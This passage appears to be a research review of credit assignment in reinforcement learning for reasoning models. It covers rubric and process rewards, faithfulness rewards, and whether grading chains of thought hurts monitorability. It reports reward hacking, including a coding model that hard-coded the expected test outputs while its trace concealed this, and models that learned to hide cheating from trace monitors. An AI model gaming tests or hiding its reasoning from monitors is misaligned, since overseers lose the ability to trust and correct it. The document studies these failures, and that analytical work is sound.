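Mang and colleagues replaced the answer reward entirely with scores from grading rubrics. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each training problem, aimed at the kinds of flaws they had found in their earlier analysis. A solution might earn points for checking that x isn't zero before dividing by it, or for showing how one result leads to the next. Each rubric has to work for any valid method, not only the one in a reference solution.

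Gemini then graded sample solutions against these rubrics, and a 4B model learned to predict Gemini's grades. This model, the Rubric Reward Model, supplied the reward in training. It was better at finding flawed positives than an existing PRM, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.38, but about 18 percent of the solutions it gave full marks were still flawed.

Mang and colleagues used Verified Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On the 2024 AIME, this was 26.7 percent for a 4B model trained on answers and 62.6 percent for the same model trained on rubrics. Ordinary Pass@1024, which checks only the answer, also rose from about 58 to 84 percent. This suggests the rubrics helped the model answer more problems, as well as improving its explanations of problems it could already answer.

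Miracle steps fell by 71 percent, from 175 to 50. Cases of neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer, more detailed solutions, which give the model more chances to make mistakes.

Longer solutions could also be a form of reward hacking if the reward model gives higher scores for length itself. Mang and colleagues argue against this because longer responses were less likely to pass Gemini's check (the correlation was −0.24). But that correlation could arise because harder problems need longer solutions and produce more failures. Comparing long and short solutions to the same problem would be a better test. Training also lasted only 200 steps, so problems like the one that appeared at step 270 in PURE might not have had time to develop,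 although steps in the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

### Is the judge that measures success independent?

In the rubric experiment, Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the examples that trained the reward model, and judged the final results. If Gemini consistently overlooks some kind of error, the reward won't discourage it and the evaluation won't detect it.

Mang and colleagues addressed this by having annotators check Gemini's verdicts on both models. They found no sign that Gemini favored the model trained on rubrics, and its verdicts agreed well with the annotators' (an F1 score of 0.90). This is good evidence that the improvement is real, but even a low rate of wrongly accepted solutions matters when a model needs only one accepted solution in 1,024 attempts. Suppose Gemini wrongly accepts 3 percent of flawed solutions, and its mistakes are independent. If a model reaches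 the right answer to a problem 50 times, always through flawed reasoning, the chance that Gemini accepts at least one of those solutions is about 78 percent. The rubric-trained model reached the right answer on more problems, so it had more opportunities to benefit from such mistakes. They affect its advantage less at smaller numbers of attempts.

FAPO's evaluation has a similar weakness, because Qwen3-32B labelled the judge's training data and also measured how many flaws remained. Ding and colleagues had people check 60 correct answers from each model, 20 per test set. The checkers found flaws in 15 answers from the ordinary model and 9 from the FAPO model. This difference favours FAPO but could easily have arisen by chance. The gains in accuracy are more secure, because they were measured against answer keys and not by the judge.

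Agrawal and colleagues compared VeriGate with a model trained to maximize the Qwen PRM's score for the whole trace. As an outside check, they scored both models' traces with the Math-Shepherd PRM, which wasn't used to train either model. Both models answered correctly less than 2 percent of the time.

| Training method | Average score from the Qwen PRM | Average score from Math-Shepherd's PRM |
|---|---|---|
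| Maximizing the Qwen PRM's score | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The first model scores much higher with the PRM that trained it and much lower with the other, which strongly suggests reward hacking. But the second PRM's scores don't establish that VeriGate's steps were valid, because Math-Shepherd's labels reflect usefulness rather than validity.

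## Why can step-level credit harm a model that is not yet faithful?

Step-level credit can harm a model that is not yet faithful when the credit comes from a judge that only reads the trace, because such a judge can reward only what looks useful. If the model didn't use a step to reach its answer, rewarding that step teaches the model to write whatever the judge finds convincing, without improving the answer. *Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, relies on a judge like this and predicts that traces will become more faithful.

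### A reviewer that shares out the reward

In the proposal, a model earns a reward only if it solves the task. A separate model, the reviewer, then reads the finished trace and decides which steps deserve credit. In the author's example, a problem about a farmer with 100 feet of fencing, the reviewer splits the trace into lettered steps and might conclude that step G solved the problem, F failed, and E helped by suggesting G. The reviewer can choose steps of any size and use any argument about why a step mattered, so the author expects reviews to improve as models get smarter.

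One proposed way to train on a review gives the reward to every token in a useful step and zero to all other tokens. Another edits the trace and trains the model on the edited version. For example, if the second of three steps was irrelevant, the reviewer replaces it with a sentence explaining that, because of step A, the model can ignore approach B and try C. This could make traces shorter and clearer, but the new sentence gives a reason the model may never have used, so the model would learn to repeat the reviewer's account of its reasoning.

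The reviewer can't see the network's internal activity. The author considers this an advantage, because the model then has to write down its real reasoning to get accurate credit.

### Why faithful traces are supposed to win

The argument depends on four claims:

1. A reviewer can tell which steps contributed to success if the trace is faithful. If it isn't, the credit will be noisy or wrong.
2. A model learns more from a trace with accurate credit.
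3. Training therefore strengthens the tendencies that produce faithful traces, and over many updates these displace the others.
4. The model can't gain by fooling the reviewer, because the outcome fixes the total reward and the reviewer only divides it.

The author calls a trace faithful if it contains every piece of information that could have been a decision point in the model's internal reasoning, except what is obvious to everyone involved.

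The author also warns that a model that starts out too unfaithful might not benefit, and "could even be harmed by incorrect credit assignment". This is a bootstrapping problem, because the method is supposed to make traces faithful but may work only if they are fairly faithful already.

People are bad at telling which steps in a reasoning trace mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people 50 questions about traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Each question highlighted one sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. Participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. In one trace, removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters," but removing an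 earlier sentence that gave the same distance did not.

This test is harder than the reviewer's job in some ways. Removing a sentence can change the wording of the model's next thought without changing its answer, and the models solved all of these grade-school problems anyway. The reviewers would also be language models, not people. But *C2-Faith* (2026) finds that language models are much worse at locating a step that doesn't follow logically than at detecting that a trace contains one. They also overrate traces with missing reasoning. This is a problem for the first claim, because a reviewer that doesn't notice the missing reasoning will confidently credit whatever steps are there.

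According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), language models are the best detectors of unfaithful traces overall, but they do worse when the answer is wrong. That weakness may matter less here, since only right answers earn a reward.

The author cites *Thought Anchors* (2025) as evidence that researchers can identify which steps matter. That study replaced a sentence in a model's reasoning with one that had a different meaning, let the model continue, and measured how its final answers changed. Plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as backtracking, mattered more than calculations. But the researchers found the important steps by rerunning the model, so the study doesn't show that a reviewer could find them by reading.

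The second claim has better support, since models trained with VinePPO learned more from each update when the credit was less noisy. The third is the weakest, because a policy gradient update depends on the credit a trace gets now, not on how much the model learns from it. If a faithful trace makes the model better at algebra, its unfaithful traces may benefit just as much, since the same network produces them. Faithful traces gain an advantage only if the new skill helps mainly when the model works through the text. In that case, the outcome reward would favor them even without a reviewer.

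The decorative fence trace is also a counterexample to the first claim. A reviewer that sees only the written steps must give it the same credit as the sound trace, so the unfaithful model's signal is no noisier than the faithful model's.

### What happens to a step the model ignores

The following derivation is this reference's own, not the proposal's. Suppose the model's next step will be unused, so its success rate is V whatever it writes there. Let m(step) be the probability that the reviewer marks a particular wording as useful, and assume this probability depends only on the text so far. A marked step gets credit R − b, where R is the outcome reward (1 or 0) and b is the baseline. An unmarked step gets zero credit.

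For any given wording, the reviewer's mark and the outcome are independent, so the average credit is m(step) × (V − b). Averaging over everything the model might write gives the update

Σ π(step) × m(step) × (V − b) × ∇log π(step)

Since π × ∇log π = ∇π, this equals

(V − b) × ∇(probability that the reviewer marks the step as useful)

Uniform credit treats every step as marked, so the probability that a step is marked is always 1 and its gradient is zero. The proposal mentions no baseline, and without one (b = 0) the update always favors text that looks useful to the reviewer, unless the model never succeeds.

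For example, suppose V is 0.6 and the model is equally likely to write either of two wordings. The reviewer marks the first as useful 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent of the time. The average push on the first wording's logit, the adjustable score that determines its probability, is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.12

The success rate stays at 0.6 whichever wording the model uses more often, so the outcome reward does not counter the push toward the first wording. That push weakens only as the second wording disappears, and is about 0.04 once the model writes the first wording 90 percent of the time.

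The push is strongest when the model always succeeds. The model that produced the decorative trace recalls 625 every time, so V is 1 and the push in the same example would be 0.20. GRPO would give that model no update.

The bias remains even when a real reviewer reads the whole trace, including what comes after the step. With b = 0, only successful traces receive any credit, so the same formula applies to the probability that the reviewer marks the step in a successful trace.

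The derivation suggests that the method could do harm even if faithful reasoning doesn't improve performance, contrary to the paper's argument. Accuracy might not change, but the unused text would increasingly match the reviewer's idea of good reasoning, making it harder for a human reader to notice that the model was ignoring it.

### How unfaithful is too unfaithful?

Accuracy can suffer too if the model uses its text only some of the time. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a plain, correct line or a polished line with an error. When it uses the line, it succeeds 90 percent of the time after the plain one and 30 percent after the polished one. When it ignores the line, it succeeds 60 percent of the time either way. The reviewer marks the polished line as useful 60 percent of the time and the plain one 40 percent.

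The table shows the average push on the plain line's logit, calculated as before.

| Type of credit | When the model uses the line | When it ignores the line |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +0.15 | 0 |
| Reviewer, no baseline | +0.045 | −0.03 |
| Reviewer, baseline of 0.6 | +0.075 | 0 |

If the model uses the plain line in a fraction q of its traces, reviewer credit without a baseline gives it an average push of 0.045q − 0.03(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 0.4. Below 0.4, training makes the error more common, even though uniform credit would make it less common at any q above zero.

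The effect could then reinforce itself. As the polished line spreads, relying on the text gives worse results than ignoring it, so the outcome reward starts to favor ignoring it. Above the 40 percent threshold, the plain line spreads and relying on the text gives better results. The author's hope and warning could therefore both be right, depending on where the model starts. The threshold comes from invented numbers, and nobody knows where it would be for a real model and reviewer. In this example, there would be no threshold if the reviewer preferred the plain line.

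### Does a fixed total leave nothing to game?

The author argues that a model trying to fool the reviewer is playing a zero-sum game against itself, because it can change only which tokens receive the reward, not the total reward. But under the proposed rule, every marked step adds to the total, which again creates the padding problem.

Trainers could keep a trace's total reward constant by splitting a single reward among the marked steps. If they then credit each token with the trace's total, the reviewer's division has no effect and the method is just uniform credit. If they credit each token with its own step's share, a step can gain credit at the expense of the others.

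Suppose a successful trace has one used step, which the reviewer always marks, and one unused step with the two wordings from before. If the reviewer marks both steps, each gets half the reward. The unused step's average share is 0.45 with the convincing wording and 0.05 with the other. With V at 0.6, the push toward the convincing wording is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.06. With the convincing wording, the used step's average share falls from 0.95 to 0.55. The shares always add up to 1, but the model still learns to write convincing filler and learns less from the used step.

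The author considers whether a model might learn to make each part of a trace look useful, but can't think of a dangerous example. The author argues that the model would first have to learn whether its previous step was useful, which is what the method is supposed to teach. But the algebra in the decorative trace only has to read like the next line of a correct solution, so the model can write it without knowing whether the previous step was useful.

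Training can become unstable even when the total credit stays fixed. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* describes a method that moves credit between tokens without a reviewer. It reduces the credit of tokens that are very sensitive to information about the outcome, then rescales the rest to keep the total the same. Moderate reductions worked best, and stronger ones destabilized training.

### Three kinds of credit on the fence problem

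The next table compares uniform credit, resampling and the proposal's 0-or-1 rule on the four fence traces. It uses the success rates from the earlier examples and assumes that the reviewer marks every step that seems to lead to the answer.

| Trace | Uniform credit (GRPO) | Resampled credit | Reviewer credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Same credit for every line, positive if other attempts fail | Positive for lines that raise the success rate, zero for lines the model would always write | 1 for every line |
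| Lucky | Same as the sound trace, including for the false claim | +0.3 for the false claim | 1 for every line, including the false claim |
| Slipped | Same negative credit for every line | +0.15 for the equation, +0.50 for the peak, −0.90 for the multiplication | 0 for every line |
| Decorative | 0 if every attempt succeeds, otherwise noise | 0 for every line | 1 for every line |

The lucky trace is hard for a reviewer to judge because the false claim did lead to the answer. A reviewer instructed to look for steps that contributed should mark the claim as useful. If it doesn't, it is judging whether the claim is valid instead.

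In the trace with the arithmetic slip, a careful reviewer can easily find "25 × 25 = 600". But the wrong final answer earns no reward to divide among the steps, so finding the error neither rewards the correct steps nor penalizes the wrong one.

When a faithful trace contains an idle remark, a reviewer can give it zero credit immediately, whereas uniform credit needs many traces to average out the noise. A review also avoids the many continuations that resampling needs. Both benefits depend on the reviewer recognizing which lines are idle.

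### Would the remedies work?

The proposal is to start the training earlier, before the stage that trains a model on human preferences. Starting conditions probably matter, since Yu and colleagues found a link between a task's initial and final scores. But an earlier start helps only if the model uses more of its text at that stage, and the proposal includes no evidence that it does. Early step credit may also be less effective. Xie and colleagues found that rewarding correct steps could slow training at first, because those steps didn't yet lead to right answers, and that it became more helpful later. Teaching the model to use its text before introducing a reviewer seems more promising than introducing the reviewer sooner.

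A second suggestion is to begin with structured tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the author expects reasoning to be more faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) gives this some support. It tested 11 ways of detecting unfaithful traces on more than 1,000 expert-labelled traces, and found detection harder in subjects that depend heavily on knowledge. But Zhao and colleagues found many decorative steps in traces on MATH problems, so mathematical traces can be unfaithful too. *FaithCoT-Bench* also found detection harder with more advanced models, so smarter reviewers may not be enough if the models they review are improving too. It would make more sense to choose tasks that the model can't solve without writing out its work, whatever the subject.

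One proposed way to reduce mistakes is to use several leading models as reviewers and train only on the parts of a trace where they agree. But as *VoirDire* (2026) notes, combining judges doesn't necessarily remove a bias they share. Suppose three reviewers each independently mark one wording as useful 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Requiring all three to agree reduces the push only from 0.12 to 0.11, and a majority vote increases it to 0.14 because it makes their shared preference more consistent.

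The human readers whom Levy and colleagues tested had this problem. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, but the most popular choice was right only 40 percent of the time. Voting works better for checking whether a step is correct. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of checks from two to eight, a 1.5B model's average score on three general test sets rose from 33.2 to 35.0 percent.

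Another remedy suggested by the derivation is to set the baseline b equal to the success rate V at each point. The average push on an unused step is then zero, whatever the reviewer prefers. In the example with the plain and polished lines, a baseline of 0.6 also makes training favor the correct line at every value of q, but the push is half as strong as with uniform credit.

Trainers would have to subtract this baseline before applying the reviewer's marks. If they subtract it from every token afterwards, it cancels out on average, as an ordinary baseline does, and the push of 0.12 returns.

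GRPO's group mean is also the wrong baseline for most of the trace, because it estimates the success rate from the question alone, before any steps are written. Suppose the mean is 0.6, but a good step has raised the success rate to 0.9. An unused line written next is still pushed toward convincing wording by 0.06. After a mistake that lowers the success rate to 0.2, an unused line is pushed away from convincing wording by 0.08. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing when it is doing well and less convincing when it isn't. A matched baseline would remove this harm, but it needs a separate estimate at each point, which brings back the extra compute of resampling. It also wouldn't encourage the model to start using an unused step, because that step would get no push in either direction.

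In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) assign credit without a reviewer. They hide part of the trace and measure how much the probability of the answer drops. The parts with the largest drops get more credit, so even a convincing step gets no extra credit unless it affects the answer.

### Has anyone tested the proposal?

No published experiment appears to have tested Deliberative Credit Assignment. The author describes it as theoretical, with experiments planned, starting with mathematical word problems.

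CAPO, a similar method by Xie and colleagues, penalizes steps that its judge flags as wrong, whatever the final answer. The average update on an unused step therefore favors text that the judge won't flag. CAPO improved accuracy, but its judge checks whether steps are correct, which is easier to tell from the text than whether they contributed to the answer.

*CriticSearch* (2025) is closer to the proposal. It trains AI agents that search for information, using a language model to judge the individual actions in each finished attempt. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO and with the paper's own method on household tasks, online shopping and search. In that method, a language model compares a successful attempt with failed ones and picks out a short segment that may have made the difference.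 The method then resamples eight attempts from just before the segment and eight from just after it to measure the segment's advantage, which becomes extra credit if it is positive.

| Method | Average score, 2B model | Average score, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| CriticSearch | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| Judge plus fresh attempts | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Direct credit from a reviewer didn't reduce average accuracy in these tests, although the 2B model's shopping score fell from 42.5 percent with GRPO to 39.2 percent with CriticSearch. This is some evidence against severe harm. But an agent's actions are harder to ignore than lines of algebra, because a search returns new information. Jung and colleagues also report only task scores, so we can't tell whether the agents' written reasoning became more faithful or just more convincing.

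On the search task, the fresh attempts showed an improvement for 58.5 to 72.4 percent of the segments the judges chose, depending on the judge, compared with 19.5 percent of segments chosen at random. So a language model can often pick out useful actions by reading, but it also picks many for which the fresh attempts showed no improvement. Training with the largest judge, GPT-5.4, produced a worse agent than training with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on all three tasks, which doesn't fit the expectation that smarter judges assign credit better.

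Some of the bias remains even after this check, because Jung and colleagues ignore negative differences, so luck can only add credit. If a segment has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time, eight attempts from each side will show an apparent improvement about 40 percent of the time. The average bonus is about 0.10, so training still slightly favors actions that merely look important to the judge.

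## Can faithfulness itself be rewarded?

Faithfulness can be rewarded only indirectly, because it depends on how a model reached its answer, and a program can't check that from the text. Researchers therefore reward something they can measure and hope that faithfulness improves with it. They have tried rewarding traces that agree with a source, traces that lead other models to the same answer, and traces whose removal changes the answer. Yu and colleagues had some success with the last two kinds of reward, but other experiments have found problems with both.

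### Agreement with a source

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduce FaithRL, a method for small models that answer questions about a passage of text. They call a sentence faithful if the passage supports it. This meaning is closer to validity, so a model could write a trace that the passage fully supports and still take its answer from memory.

Nie and colleagues first tested a 1.5B reasoning model on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The passage supported 67 percent of the answers, but only 6 percent of the reasoning traces were free of unsupported sentences. Many of those sentences were asides. When the researchers checked only the sentences most relevant to the answer, 39 percent of the traces had no unsupported ones. Training with GRPO made the answers better supported but the traces less faithful to the passage.

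They also tested whether an unsupported claim can do harm even when the final answer is right. GPT-5.2 wrote five new questions around such claims, the model being tested tried each question five times, and the researchers kept the question it got wrong most often. These attacks succeeded 59 percent of the time against the 1.5B model and 49 percent against Qwen3-1.7B. So a false claim in a successful trace can show up later as a wrong answer to another question, but keeping only the worst question probably inflates the rates. If the rates were calculated from the same five attempts used to choose the question, attacks on a model that fails 30 percent of the time on every question would appear to succeed 54 percent of the time.

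FaithRL sets the reward for each sentence in the trace as follows:

- If the final answer is wrong, every token in the trace gets −1.
- If the answer is right, a small detector compares each sentence with the passage. A supported sentence gets +1 and an unsupported one gets −1.
- A supported sentence that nearly repeats an earlier one loses 0.2. The next repeat of the same sentence loses 0.4, and so on until the reward reaches zero.

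The last rule deters the kind of padding that PRMs can reward. A further penalty applies to repeated phrases.

FaithRL also cuts a trace just before the first unsupported sentence, resamples the ending, and puts both versions in the same GRPO group. If the original version gets −1 and the new one gets +1, the shared opening gets an average of 0, the old ending gets −1 and the new ending gets +1.

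Across five test sets, the 1.5B model's accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 44.9 before training to 62.3, whereas GRPO alone reduced it to 38.7. The gains over GRPO were much smaller for two Qwen3 models, at about 1 and 4 points. On NewsQA, the share of unsupported sentences in the 1.5B model's successful traces fell from 21 to 7.5 percent. A model other than the detector counted these sentences, so the improvement probably didn't come only from fooling the detector.

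Resampling accounted for most of the improvement in how often the passage supported the model's answers. The passage supported 66 percent of the 1.5B model's answers before training, 67 percent after training without resampling, and 80 percent after training with the full method.

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in a similar sense for medical questions. Its models can search for evidence before they answer. Clinicians helped design criteria for five parts of this work: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. A language model scores each step on the relevant criteria. The method compares that score with those of other steps taken in similar situations and adds the result to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.05.

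| Reward | Average accuracy, 1.7B model | Average accuracy, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Right answers and one score for the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Right answers and a score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The criteria helped very little until credit went to individual steps. The models also met more of the criteria after training, although the reward trained them to do so. The judge can assess whether a model found relevant evidence and applied it sensibly, but not whether the model already had the answer and searched for a citation afterwards.

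### Traces that other models can follow

If a trace really leads to its answer, another model should be able to take over partway through and reach the same answer. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a reward in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. In their method, REMUL, the model being trained writes a trace and an answer. The trainers cut the trace off after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its lines and give each shortened trace to three "listener" models, which continue it without seeing the answer. The reward is the number of the nine continuations that reach the same answer as the model being trained, whether or not that answer is right.

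The decorative fence trace would probably earn all nine points, because any competent listener would reach 625 from any point in the trace. The reward doesn't subtract the agreement listeners would have reached without the trace, so it could also favor answers that most models would give anyway.

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained two 14B models on 1,250 puzzles and tested them on four other sets of reasoning problems. They measured how often a model mentioned a hint that had changed its answer, and calculated two further scores between 0 and 1. One score rises when the model needs more of its trace to answer correctly. The other rises when errors inserted into the trace affect the answer more. These are the averages for Qwen3-14B, calculated from the paper's results:

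| What training rewarded | Accuracy | Hint mentioned | Needs its trace | Affected by inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Listener agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Right answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Both, in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Mentioning hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| REMUL (agreement, then answers separately) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

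Rewarding agreement improved all three measures of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by 3 points. Rewarding right answers did the opposite. Combining the two rewards lowered accuracy below its starting point and didn't improve faithfulness. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two rewards conflict. The weighting may be part of the problem, though, because the combined reward gave up to nine points for agreement and only three for a right answer.

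REMUL avoids the combined reward by training in two stages. It first rewards agreement, then teaches the model the right answers by imitation, with a loss that covers only the answer tokens. The second stage recovered the lost accuracy, but it could also teach the model to answer directly from the question, and all three faithfulness measures fell slightly compared with the first stage alone.

The model trained to mention hints did so far more often than any other version, yet it depended less on its trace than the original model did. This shows that a measure of faithfulness can improve without faithfulness itself improving. REMUL's gains are smaller but more convincing, because they appear on measures that weren't part of its reward. But they depended on having different kinds of listeners, since most of the gain in hint mentions disappeared when the researchers used three copies of Qwen3-14B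 instead.

### A bonus for needing the trace

Another approach is to reward the model when its answer changes after someone removes part of the trace. *Why2Speak* tested this with Qwen3-8B. The model reads a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. Speaking is right only about 13 percent of the time. The reward is

(1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

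Dependence is 1 if the model's decision after the full trace differs from its decision after a shortened one, and 0 if they match. A correct decision earns 1.3 if the model needed the rest of the trace to reach it, and 1 if it didn't.

The control replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. In the untrained model, cutting the trace in half changed 27.7 percent of decisions, while the filler changed 40.3 percent. This comparison is ambiguous by itself because the filler also removes more of the content, but the direction of the changes is more informative. Nearly all of them were from silence to speaking, and this model almost always speaks when it writes no reasoning. So disturbing the trace tends to return the model to its default of speaking, whatever the missing text contained.

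A model can therefore earn the bonus just by needing a block of reasoning to be there. *Why2Speak* gives this as one explanation for why training did not noticeably improve the model's decisions or the measures of faithfulness.

To isolate the effect of the content, the study took the share of decisions that changed with filler and subtracted the share that changed after the cut. A positive difference means the model kept its original decision more often with half of its real reasoning than with filler.

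| Model | Effect of content, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before training | +12.6 |
| Trained on right decisions, three runs | +4.6, −7.0, +11.0 |
| Trained with the bonus, three runs | +8.0, +11.0, +6.3 |

The three runs with the bonus averaged +8.4 and those without it averaged +2.9, so the bonus may have preserved some dependence on content. But runs with the same reward differed by up to 18 points, far more than the gap between the averages, so comparing one run of each could have favored either reward.

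Weak training may also have contributed to the poor decisions, but one result makes this less likely. In the original setup, about 15 of every 16 groups were unanimous, so the model learned nothing from them. More varied sampling reduced this to about 3 in 16, and the decisions still didn't improve. This doesn't show whether the bonus would work with a stronger signal.

Subtracting the effect of filler from the reward would address the problem with format. A reward based on cuts would still favor traces in which the model decides late. In the fence problem, a model that left the line about the peak until the end would get a higher reward than one that solved the problem early and then checked its work.

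### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia, Benton and Easley leave the reward alone and change what the model learns from it. An ordinary update can strengthen either route to the answer, and they tried four ways to weaken the direct one from the question:

- The update mask stops the answer tokens from looking at the question while the trainer calculates the update. The network has to predict the answer through the trace.
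- The gradient mask lets the answer tokens look at the question but stops the update from strengthening those connections.
- CoT Gradient lets only the token positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the network's parameters.
- FACT disturbs the network's internal representation of the question and trains the model to produce the rewarded output despite the disturbance.

The model writes its traces and earns its rewards exactly as in GRPO. No judge or second model takes part in the training.

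In the arithmetic task with hints that were right 75 percent of the time, all four methods made the hint's number appear in the trace more often. This measure can overstate how open the model is about using the hint, because a model that copies the number may present it as its own result. With CoT Gradient, the model also gave more correct answers when the hint was wrong.

The result was clearer on a coding task, where the model had to repair a program and could see the tests that determined its reward. It soon passed almost all of these tests but only about 32 percent of a hidden set, because it often wrote a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. After ordinary training, the trace almost never revealed this. The table appeared in the trace much more often with CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, but not with the gradient mask. None of the methods stopped the cheating,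 but the three that exposed the table would have given a monitor reading the trace a much better chance of catching it.

In the 7B model that trained on mathematics without hints, CoT Gradient also kept explicit mentions of wrong hints steady through training instead of letting them decline. The model was as accurate as with ordinary GRPO and followed the hints about as often. The researchers didn't test the two masks here because they use too much memory for a model of this size.

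Sending information through the trace doesn't guarantee that the words describe it. A network can carry information about the question in its internal activity at any position, even where the visible word is filler. But a separate model that read only the text also became more certain of the answer after training with CoT Gradient, so at least some of the information was in the words. Even then, the text could supply the answer without explaining it, for example if a trace consisted of "The answer is 625" followed by unused algebra.

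### The case against grading the trace

Many researchers who want to monitor models through their traces object to rewarding the trace at all. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, notes that an ungraded trace may contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. If a grader scores the trace too, the model may learn to write traces that look better and reveal less. In earlier experiments, models penalized for writing about cheating learned to hide it and kept cheating.

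Even a grader that checks only for sound reasoning could cause this problem. Suppose the model that wrote the decorative fence trace had instead written honestly, "I have seen this problem before, and the answer is 625." A strict grader would mark that down as unjustified and give the algebra full marks. The model would learn to replace a true account of its reasoning with a false one in which every step is correct. This does more direct harm than reviewer bias or the padding that fools a PRM, because the model loses reward specifically for being honest.

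OpenAI's recommendations for reinforcement learning, published on September 29, 2026, reflect the objection. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, to prevent models from learning to evade monitoring.

OpenAI has also broken this rule by accident. In some of the training for its recent models, language models that helped set the reward could see the trace. OpenAI examined whether this had made the trained models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses the evidence that it had not, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The evidence is reassuring about these models, but accidental grading in part of the training is a weak test of what deliberate grading would do.

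OpenAI is concerned with monitorability, which differs from faithfulness. Its paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in a model's behavior, such as deception. A trace can leave out much of the computation and still reveal a plan to cheat. The same study found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models didn't appear to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now measures monitorability during training and before it deploys a model.

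Other developers have been more willing to reward the trace. DeepSeek objected to PRMs on practical grounds, and it rewarded R1's traces for staying in one language. Ding and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, use a judge that reads every trace.

### The reply, and methods that don't read the text

Supporters of step-level rewards can make the strong reply that leaving the trace ungraded doesn't keep it faithful. Rewarding only right answers made unsupported sentences more common in the traces that Nie and colleagues studied. It also lowered all three measures used by Sivakumaran and colleagues, and made mentions of wrong hints less common in the runs by Jia, Benton and Easley.

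These results show that training on answers alone carries its own risk, but not that grading the text removes it, since the grader still can't see whether the model used what it wrote. Whether to grade the text also depends on what the trace is for. A doctor checking a diagnosis benefits from reasoning that the evidence supports, even if the model reached the diagnosis another way. Someone looking for signs of deception needs to know what the model was doing, and polished reasoning could make that harder to see.

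Several methods give or redirect credit without grading the text. They include resampling, Khandoga and colleagues' method of hiding parts of a trace, the dependence bonus in *Why2Speak*, and Jia, Benton and Easley's changes to the update. REMUL is a borderline case because its listeners read the trace, but the reward depends only on the answers they reach.

These methods wouldn't penalize the model for writing "I have seen this problem before" just because a grader disliked it, but they can still change how the model writes. Resampling reinforces a false claim if it helps, and a dependence bonus can favor a trace that delays its decisive line. With REMUL, the honest sentence would earn full marks only if the listeners also reached 625, which they probably would on a familiar problem. On an obscure problem that only the trained model had memorized, the listeners might not reach the answer,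 so the model could earn more by inventing a derivation for them to follow.
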